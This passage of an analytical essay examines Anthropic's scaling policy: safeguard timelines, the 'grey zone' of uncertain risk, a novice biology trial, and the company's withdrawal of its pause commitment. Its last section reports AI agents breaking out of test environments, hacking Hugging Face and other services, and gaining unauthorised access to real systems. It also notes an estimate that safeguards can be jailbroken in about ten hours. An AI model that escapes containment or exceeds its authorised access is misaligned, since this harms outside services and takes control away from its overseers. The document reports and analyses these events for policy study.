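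Testing before internal use would be safer, though a dangerous model can also do harm during the test itself.

Defenders answer that companies can test often enough that each model is only slightly more capable than the last one tested. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training so it could test a model before training finished. This works as long as ability grows fairly smoothly. Even a new training method as important as the transformer, which made training about seven times more efficient, need not surprise the company, because the model would still pass through weaker stages during training. But a company that did not test at those stages could use up the whole sixfold margin in one run.

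Tracking a training run gives no warning of improvements that people make after it ends. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, became much better at exploiting software flaws when another team used better tools and a better method, without any new training. Anthropic could not measure the effect of such improvements, so version 2.0 of its policy counted them in calendar time. The company left some headroom in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after a test, but admitted that the effects were very difficult to estimate. It had to show only that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. The margin therefore covered gradual improvement better than a sudden breakthrough, for which a developer has the least time to prepare.

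### How long safeguards take

Suppose a company needs L months to build its safeguards, and the length of task an AI model can complete doubles every d months. By the time the safeguards are ready, that length will have grown by a factor of 2<sup>L/d</sup>.

About 20 months passed between Anthropic's first policy and its activation of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can do doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days, a little over four months, from 2023 onwards. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when a company began 20 months of work on its safeguards, the best models when it finished would do tasks of about seven hours with a doubling every seven months, or 32 hours with a doubling every four.

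If models became dangerous once they could complete 32-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks they could complete doubled every four months, a company that needed 20 months to prepare safeguards would have to start when models could manage only one-hour tasks. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would grow about 39-fold in those 20 months, so a sixfold margin would run out long before the safeguards were ready.

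This is an illustration, and task length does not measure danger. A model that can work alone on software for a day may be no better at helping someone make a pathogen, and a short task can be dangerous too. Test scores in general are hard to convert into risk. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) comparison of government guidance with company policies, criticized Anthropic's early threshold for autonomous replication for this reason.

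The 20 months also don't show how quickly the safeguards could have been built. Anthropic activated them when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and it might have finished sooner under more pressure. A company can start building safeguards long before its models near the threshold. If the safeguards still aren't ready in time, a conditional pause lets the company take as long as it needs, but the model that crossed the threshold already exists and competitors can keep training theirs.

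Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is the best available evidence on whether a company can be ready in time. Anthropic says the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the business. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the policy much of the credit. Making a model hard to misuse required many teams to cooperate, and he believed they would not have achieved it without something very like the policy. His account is well informed but not independent, because he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and led the drafting of version 3.0.

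The record on security is less clear. According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic understood the ASL-3 standard to require that even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them. He thought this was unrealistic in the time they had. Others understood the standard not to cover theft by such insiders, and he thought the company probably met this lower standard.

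Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) settled the question in favour of the lower standard. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats its safeguards had to cover, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been a sensible clarification, but it means the company was ready in time partly because of how it defined the standard.

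One commenter on Karnofsky's post also doubted the protection against misuse. The commenter believed that someone could get around the restrictions on almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The commenter had spent only about five hours thinking about this and admitted that the estimate might be wrong. If it is right, the safeguards were in place on time but did little against the most determined attackers.

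The next level looked much harder. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in time without a pause or something close to one. This difficulty contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause.

### The grey zone

In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of scaling policies. The template for these policies assumed that a company would at some point recognise that its models were dangerous, and could then tell governments so. By 2026, Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" at which this would happen. The line would have had to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risks, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

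Karnofsky now saw a potentially vast gap between the point where a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low and the point where it can make a widely convincing case that the risk is high. He called this gap the grey zone and expected Anthropic to spend a long time in it.

His example was Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company activated in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

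Anthropic describes the same problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about biology without being much help to a novice in a laboratory, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty made the case weak.

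Anthropic had foreseen part of this, writing in a footnote to version 2.0 that there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. The policy required additional safeguards in that case, and Anthropic added them, but the footnote did not address how to convince anyone else.

The uncertainty spread from biology to automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its first threshold for that capability, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As with ASL-3, the company took a precaution before it knew whether a model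 had crossed the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come, but did not name it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) probably describes that trial. Anthropic linked to the paper as a laboratory trial it had supported in its announcement of version 3.0, published the same day as Karnofsky's post. The match is not certain, because the paper is dated six days earlier, which does not quite fit Karnofsky's word "forthcoming".

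In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks, without instructions or help from staff. Together the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, while the others could use only the internet.

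The main result was the share of each group that completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results slightly favoured the AI group. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent) and about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached almost every intermediate step that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made people less likely to succeed, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is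 weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central sequence. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it could have missed an effect large enough to matter.

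Even a more precise result might not have settled whether the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold. The threshold concerned models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon. The participants were a reasonable match for that group, since most were undergraduates and about four in five studied science, technology or related subjects. But the policy did not say how much help was significant. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each step, people could disagree about whether that was a modest improvement or an unacceptable increase in the risk of a pandemic.

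Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A more skilled user might have got more help. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were easier than their real equivalents.

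The trial was slow as well as inconclusive. It began in June 2025, after Anthropic had activated ASL-3, and the paper appeared almost eight months later. If task length was doubling every four to seven months, task length would have more than doubled in that time and might have quadrupled. Anthropic says this is a general problem, because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Quick tests can keep up with new models, but they provide weak evidence about real harm, and the laboratory trials that provide better evidence finish after companies have replaced the models tested.

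### What each side makes of the gap

To pessimists, the grey zone means that a conditional pause has no usable trigger. Scher and colleagues had argued that nobody could reliably predict when dangerous abilities would appear. The biology case suggests that people may also be unable to tell once they have appeared, since Anthropic still could not say nine months later whether its models had crossed the threshold. A company that waits for compelling evidence may get it only after the harm has happened. If it treats doubt as enough reason to pause, it has accepted the pessimists' rule that developers should stop unless they can show that continuing is safe.

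Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He expected that if Anthropic stopped as soon as it could no longer show that the risk was low, most people would see this as "crying wolf". In the political climate of early 2026, he thought, the company would look deluded and alarmist, while its competitors would be encouraged and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He could imagine circumstances in which one company should pause alone to raise the alarm. But he did not want Anthropic to commit to pausing as soon as it believed its systems were dangerous, because he thought it probably could not convince others until much later.

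Karnofsky's argument is about whether a warning would persuade other people. The threshold can still be early enough for the company itself, and the ASL-3 case suggests it was. Anthropic added safeguards because it was unsure about the risk, and there is no sign in the trial that the models of mid-2025 had already made most novices dangerous. As Christiano had expected, this threshold triggered before any irreversible catastrophe. But the tenfold reduction in risk he hoped for also depended on getting good evidence in time, and the evidence on biology was still ambiguous.

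Acting on doubt also caused Anthropic fairly little disruption in May 2025, because the safeguards were ready and the company could keep training. If the safeguards for a threshold are not ready, the same rule would require the company to stop, possibly for years, on evidence that might not convince anyone outside it. A threshold set at the first serious doubt can still give enough warning, but only if the company is willing to stop before it can prove there is a danger.

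## Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic's commitment to pause restricted it fairly little. Its ASL-3 safeguards were ready when it decided to use them in May 2025, so it could keep training. The commitment looked far more restrictive at the next thresholds. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the policy change, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. On 24 February 2026, before it had judged any model to be that capable, Anthropic adopted a policy that no longer committed it to pause.

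Anthropic therefore never had to choose between pausing and breaking its own commitment, and nobody knows which it would have done. But it withdrew the commitment once it could see what it would have to give up to keep it.

### How the promise changed

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses scaling, delays deployment, or both | It may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
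| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It makes no general promise to pause | It adopts stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead |

In the first version, Anthropic also wrote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. A commenter called aysja quoted this line in reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and complained that Anthropic now promised only to be as safe as the least safe company.

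Version 2.0 of the policy had already moved away from the principle. It reasoned that if a careless rival had reached a threshold, Anthropic's own model would add only a little risk, so Anthropic might relax its safeguards too. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle, which is one reason they worried less than other critics about the loss of the pause.

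The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the clause in version 2.0 let Anthropic cross the threshold if a reckless rival had already done so. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first, even if its model adds a great deal of risk.

Between these two versions, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it had to meet the standard. Nine months later, it changed a much larger requirement well before the deadline for meeting it.

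Under version 3.0, no test result by itself obliges Anthropic to stop. The company promises to keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do, chiefly the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund, it will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A lack of these could therefore delay a model only in those two cases. Williams and Freund also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it broke its unconditional promises.

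Anthropic itself decides whether either situation exists, and it may lack the information to do so. Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their models are, especially those they use only internally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were "transparently doing the right thing". On that wording, Anthropic would not be bound if even one competitor were careless.

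If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the decision relies partly on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk others already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still relied on Risk Reports and on Anthropic's own judgement of the remaining risk.

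### The exits in rivals' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had allowed themselves similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

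Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It could decline to adopt them without a rival having taken any specific action.

OpenAI's escape clause was the hardest of these to use, at least on paper, because it required a rival to release a dangerous system and OpenAI to tell the public. The second version of Anthropic's policy required only that a rival be about to pass a threshold. The third version came close to Google DeepMind's approach and moved the demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations. By the time Anthropic dropped its pause, the frameworks of its two main competitors already let them hold back on safeguards because of what rivals did.

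### Why Karnofsky thought the pause was a mistake

The old policy never fully defined the safeguards for the next level. Karnofsky says people generally understood it to require protection against state-backed theft once a model passed a threshold for either chemical and biological weapons or a dramatic acceleration of AI research. He saw only two ways to provide that protection in the time available. Anthropic could pause, potentially for years, or it could put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same as a pause, for instance by deploying its models only in very limited settings.

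Karnofsky and Anthropic both cite a RAND report that found its highest security level, SL5, to be "currently not possible" and probably dependent on help from national security agencies. This supports their case less than it seems to because, as Williams and Freund point out, the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was SL4, the level below. For SL4, the case rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgement of how long the work would take. But Oliver Habryka, one of the company's sharpest critics, agreed with him. Habryka, who has an amateur background in computer security, says he had told Anthropic employees for years that they could not make the company safe from state-backed hackers and would end up changing the standard.

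Anthropic could have nominally kept its commitment to pause by defining the ASL-4 safeguards so that it could easily meet them. It considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The remaining option was to actually pause. Karnofsky could imagine supporting this if the rest of the industry would do the same, or if it would make the world take notice, but he expected neither. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so he rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could trust the other to do so. He also argued that a proposal to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the leader, so Anthropic might do more for a general slowdown by staying in front.

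Several readers thought he was treating the politics as something Anthropic had no part in shaping. I.M.J. McInnis replied that the political will for a slowdown depended partly on what the leading companies told the public, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could help create it by saying that a pause was possible and desirable. Another commenter objected to dividing developers into cautious and incautious ones. The commenter argued that a cautious company has to move as fast as an incautious one to keep up with it, and saw no reason to keep calling such a company cautious.

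Karnofsky answered that he did not think a race was inevitable, but that the useful steps against it would depend on circumstances, and that a company could reduce risk in ways other than slowing down. He may be right about the effects of one company pausing alone, but any company can use the same argument. Campos predicted this in 2023, when he wrote that each developer would see itself as the one that had to stay at the frontier. By this argument, a company should continue as long as one capable competitor refuses to stop, however dangerous the models have become. Karnofsky does not accept that conclusion. He has written a private document describing circumstances in which a company would be right to pause alone, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a rule in advance.

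His whole defence reflects this distrust of rules. A rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly, but if they didn't, it can prevent a company from doing the right thing. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, or turn against safety work in general. He wants companies to get the most safety per unit of "business pain", and he had come to believe that good binding commitments were harder to write than he had thought in 2023.

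One commenter found it astonishing that people could write such long replies to Karnofsky without mentioning his financial interest in the company.

### Pressure on the company's own judgement

Karnofsky's most important evidence is how the prospect of a pause affected work at Anthropic. Staff had worked urgently on ASL-3 because they could see how to finish it, but the ASL-4 goals were so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply for a while.

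The prospect of a pause also affected how the company assessed its models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would require it to slow down or stop, which could do it extreme damage and, in Karnofsky's view, bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. When aysja pressed him, he explained that the pressure was psychological and that executives had not imposed it.

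This testimony comes from one person who wanted the policy changed, so it calls for some caution. But it is an awkward thing for an employee to admit, and the mechanism is easy to believe. The people who interpreted the tests worked for the company that would suffer if a model crossed the threshold. When the evidence supports more than one answer, even a small preference can decide which one they choose.

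Karnofsky and aysja drew opposite conclusions from this. Karnofsky wanted to remove the penalty, so that staff could describe the risk honestly without shutting down the company. But aysja thought the pressure cast doubt on whether Anthropic could govern itself at all, and that committing the company to even less was a perverse response. In aysja's view, the tension between safety and commercial success would keep growing, and Anthropic would now be free to deploy very unsafe models.

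Removing the penalty probably does make an honest report easier to write, because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to understate the risk. Some pressure remains, since customers, investors and regulators will still read the report. But an honest finding of high risk no longer leads to any particular action, so the company can report one and continue development.

Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let someone who would not bear the consequences decide when a pause was required. Version 3.0 takes a small step in this direction by requiring an outside review of some Risk Reports, but the reviewers only give an opinion and cannot make Anthropic pause. The requirement applies only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", which means roughly that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields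 that matter to international security.

Karnofsky gave practical reasons for starting so modestly. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise Anthropic publicly, and the company would struggle to respond without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety world and may become major donors to the non-profits that could do the reviews, and government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company. He conceded that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and said that Anthropic was already trying to arrange regular voluntary reviews. These obstacles are real, and they meant that in early 2026 no independent body was ready to make the judgement that a credible conditional pause depends on.

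### Why Anthropic did not wait

Even if the pause was unworkable, Anthropic could have kept the commitment until a model crossed the threshold and then invoked its escape clause. Many people expected this to cause useful public alarm, but Karnofsky thought nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He preferred to explain the change as a matter of principle while there was still time, which he thought might run out quite soon. He also thought that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that staff could not follow two sets of priorities at once, one based on what would make the risk very low and the other on what they could achieve.

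He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to a particular model. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that many staff could see early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months. For about a year before the announcement, then, people inside the company were considering whether to drop a commitment that outsiders still thought was in force.

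Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had chosen the best of three options. If it had paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Openly dropping the commitment at least told people what to expect. Mowshowitz also gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly breaking the promise just before a release. But both assessments assume that Anthropic was never going to pause, and pessimists had argued from the start that companies would not keep such promises.

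### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky still thought that the old policy had done some good, and his examples show how a written commitment can change a company without ever making it pause. In the clearest example, researchers developed Anthropic's classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make the model harder to jailbreak, that is, to make its restrictions harder to get around. The company had to fit the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling its models used the same protections.

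Each of these jobs belonged to different people with other priorities. The policy made it clear to all of them that this was a public goal with the leadership's support, and it assigned one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to coordinate them. Karnofsky was unsure whether protection against this one kind of misuse deserved so much effort.

The policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and tools faster and to concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once. Karnofsky worried that this focus drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

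A third benefit was that Anthropic had to put its reasoning in writing. When it activated ASL-3, it produced a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. When staff later wanted to weaken a protection, colleagues would tell them that they would have to justify it in the next update. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish such frameworks.

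Karnofsky believed that most of this influence came from publicly declaring a goal, and little from the threat to stop training. The distinction matters because the new policy keeps the goals and drops the threat. The ASL-3 experience cannot confirm his view, because Anthropic had both a public goal and the threat in place at the time. Staff who worked hard to finish the classifiers knew that the company had promised to hold back its models if they failed.

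### Roadmaps, reports and recommendations

Anthropic replaced the old system with three things. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The early goals included "moonshot" research projects on information security, a method of attack testing that would find more flaws than the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty programme, and central records of important development work that AI could search for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic says it will grade its progress publicly, but that the goals are not hard commitments.

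Karnofsky wanted ambitious but achievable goals, and his team asked the people who would do the work whether they could meet them. He compared this to running, where people get better times by trying to beat their personal record than the world record. This is sensible advice for managing staff, but the old targets came from an estimate of what would keep the risk low, while the new ones come largely from an estimate of what Anthropic can do. The company could achieve every goal on its roadmap, and its model could still be too dangerous to build.

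The Risk Reports are meant to reveal that gap. They describe each kind of threat, the safeguards in place and the overall risk, and compare Anthropic's measures with those it recommends for the whole industry. They also cover some models the company uses only internally, and explain why it decided to proceed. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that did this in a structured way, and the reports were much of the reason their view of version 3.0 shifted from rather negative to more positive. But Williams and Freund also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

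In its industry recommendations, Anthropic says that at certain thresholds every developer should have to provide a strong argument that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic used to make a similar promise about its own models, but it dropped both the promise and the threshold that triggered it. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

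Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have promised more without harming its position, for example by guaranteeing a minimum staff or budget for the roadmap, or by requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability. Neither measure depends on what competitors do, so the race does not explain why Anthropic left them out. Anthropic did promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor that had more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a comparable cost.

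### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky says he expected it to change as much as any other new kind of project. He was frustrated that people treated the first version as sacred. If he had known they would, he would have argued for something much less ambitious. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

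Habryka thought the impression was much more than a misunderstanding. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, usually when he complained that the company was pushing AI capabilities forward. He says they called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He also recalls employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers.

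Most of these conversations were private, but Hubinger's 2023 exchange with the critic who found the conditions for pausing vague is public. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces his reply. He pointed to the promise in big bold type on the second page and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". In 2026 Hubinger defended the reply, saying that he had been explaining the policy's conditions and had made no claim about whether they would change. He agreed that people should now put less faith in scaling policies, because his hopes for them had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

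Habryka answered by comparing Anthropic to a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The user would not be satisfied to hear that the earlier statement had accurately described the old policy. The critic in 2023 had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and Habryka argued that the true answer was that it would pause if its leaders still thought this was a good idea when the time came.

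Hubinger's defence works for what the text said, but less well for the word "commit". People can make a commitment and keep a right to amend it, as in a contract with a revision clause, but they usually need the other side's agreement or a new fact they could not have foreseen. Anthropic needed neither, and Karnofsky says that the lack of regulation, one of the main reasons for the change, was not recent news. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had also put the exception for careless rivals in a footnote of the second version. They think Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

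Some of Anthropic's staff conceded much of this. Drake Thomas supported the new policy, but said the tone of the first version and the statements of many employees in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. When asked, he said the commitments had definitely played some role in helping Anthropic recruit people worried about safety. He did not think Hubinger's reply was a good example of the problem.

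Karnofsky was not convinced that many people had relied on the promise. He had seen plenty of general claims that they had, but few details of who had promised what, or who had made an important decision because of it. He joined Anthropic in 2025, after most of the conversations Habryka describes. Habryka says Karnofsky had always been clear and consistent about the limits of the policy.

The two men disagree less about what Anthropic should have done next. Habryka thought the old policy was obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought people who break a promise should face consequences, even when keeping it would be worse. The evidence suggests that Anthropic followed the letter of its policy but withdrew an assurance it had allowed outsiders to rely on. Anyone deciding how far to trust its next assurance has reason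 to care more about that withdrawal than about its technical compliance.

### Who saw it coming

Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed by the withdrawal if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and he asked people to notice how often his cynicism about AI companies turned out to be right.

One reader wanted to give Yudkowsky credit, but asked where he had called the policy empty in advance. The reader searched his book with Soares and his other public writing, and found arguments that company policies were insufficient but none that this one was empty. Another commenter remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff in a long conversation at a 2024 conference, with perhaps thirty people in the room. The first reader agreed that those present should give him credit, but thought everyone else needed a written record. As a contrast, the reader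 cited Mikhail Samin, who had argued publicly in November 2025 that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

The prediction that Anthropic would not keep its commitment to pause was correct. Calling the whole policy "empty" goes too far, since it drove the work on classifiers and changed how the company made decisions. Yudkowsky claimed more broadly that AI companies always break promises to make large sacrifices for safety when the time comes to keep them. The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board. Yudkowsky said Google did not keep its side of the agreement.

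### One company or every company

Anthropic was the company most likely to keep such a promise voluntarily. It wrote the first scaling policy, employed several of the idea's leading defenders, and had more staff who cared about catastrophic risk than its competitors did. Its withdrawal cannot prove that every company would do the same, but it should count for more than most single cases. Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like this would lead any leading AI company to pause or slow down significantly unilaterally, and he said that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the idea.

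Anthropic met its commitments on misuse, which took a lot of effort but left the business intact, and withdrew the one that might have made it fall behind its rivals. This suggests that a voluntary policy can change what a company works on, and perhaps delay a product while the company finishes that work. It provides no evidence that such a policy can make a company stop for a long time while its rivals continue, which a conditional pause would require if the safeguards turned out to be years away.

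Some critics saw the withdrawal as part of a pattern at Anthropic. Ruben Bloom recalled employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, people pointed to the scaling policy as the reason to trust it, and then Anthropic withdrew the policy's commitment to pause. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in a confrontation with the American Department of War in early 2026. He drew the narrower lesson that a company is more likely to make a sacrifice on principle now than to keep a promise to make one later. He also proposed that Anthropic stop calling its plans commitments and instead say what it was "intending" to do.

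Laws that only require a company to publish its own framework would not solve this problem, because the company can still choose what to promise. Anthropic had written a separate document to meet its legal duties, and could revise its scaling policy without waiting for a legislature. Under Hubinger's original plan, governments would set the conditions, so that no company could change them when they became burdensome.

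The change may also make later dangers harder to notice. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without a definite threshold the risk could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adopting its reports and roadmaps. Developers may still pause without a standing promise, as companies did with some of their work later in 2026, but they make the decision at the time, when they can see what they would lose by stopping.

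## What the pauses of 2026 show

Within about six months after Anthropic decided to drop its commitment to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their most advanced work because of safety problems. Most of the stops affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. OpenAI described its summer stops in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

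| Who decided | What stopped | What triggered it | How long it lasted | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures in internal use that its tests had missed | Over by 20 July | New tests, more alignment training, closer monitoring |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach in July | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
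| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The breach, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerous | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Signs on 7 August that Astra had reached the top cyber threshold | Varied; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | A move to more secure systems, one workload at a time |
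| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised access to real computer systems | Several weeks; some were still on hold on 31 August | Software that blocks escape attempts, and manual review |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | The same incidents | Briefly for internal tests, longer for external ones | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and rules for outside testers |
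| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model's access to the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Repairs, and training without live internet access |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authorised scope | Open-ended when news of it broke in September | No restart reported at that time |

In every case, the company that stopped the work also decided when it could restart.

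### How the stops began

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can attack software. The agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before resuming it.

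The agents were taking a capability test at the time, but their score was not the reason for the stop. The harm happened during the test, before any result could have triggered a pause.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were working in an outside tester's environment and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

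The Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. OpenAI believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but the agents in the test ran without them. Capability tests therefore require a company to run its models in their most dangerous state and to contain them before it knows how capable they are.

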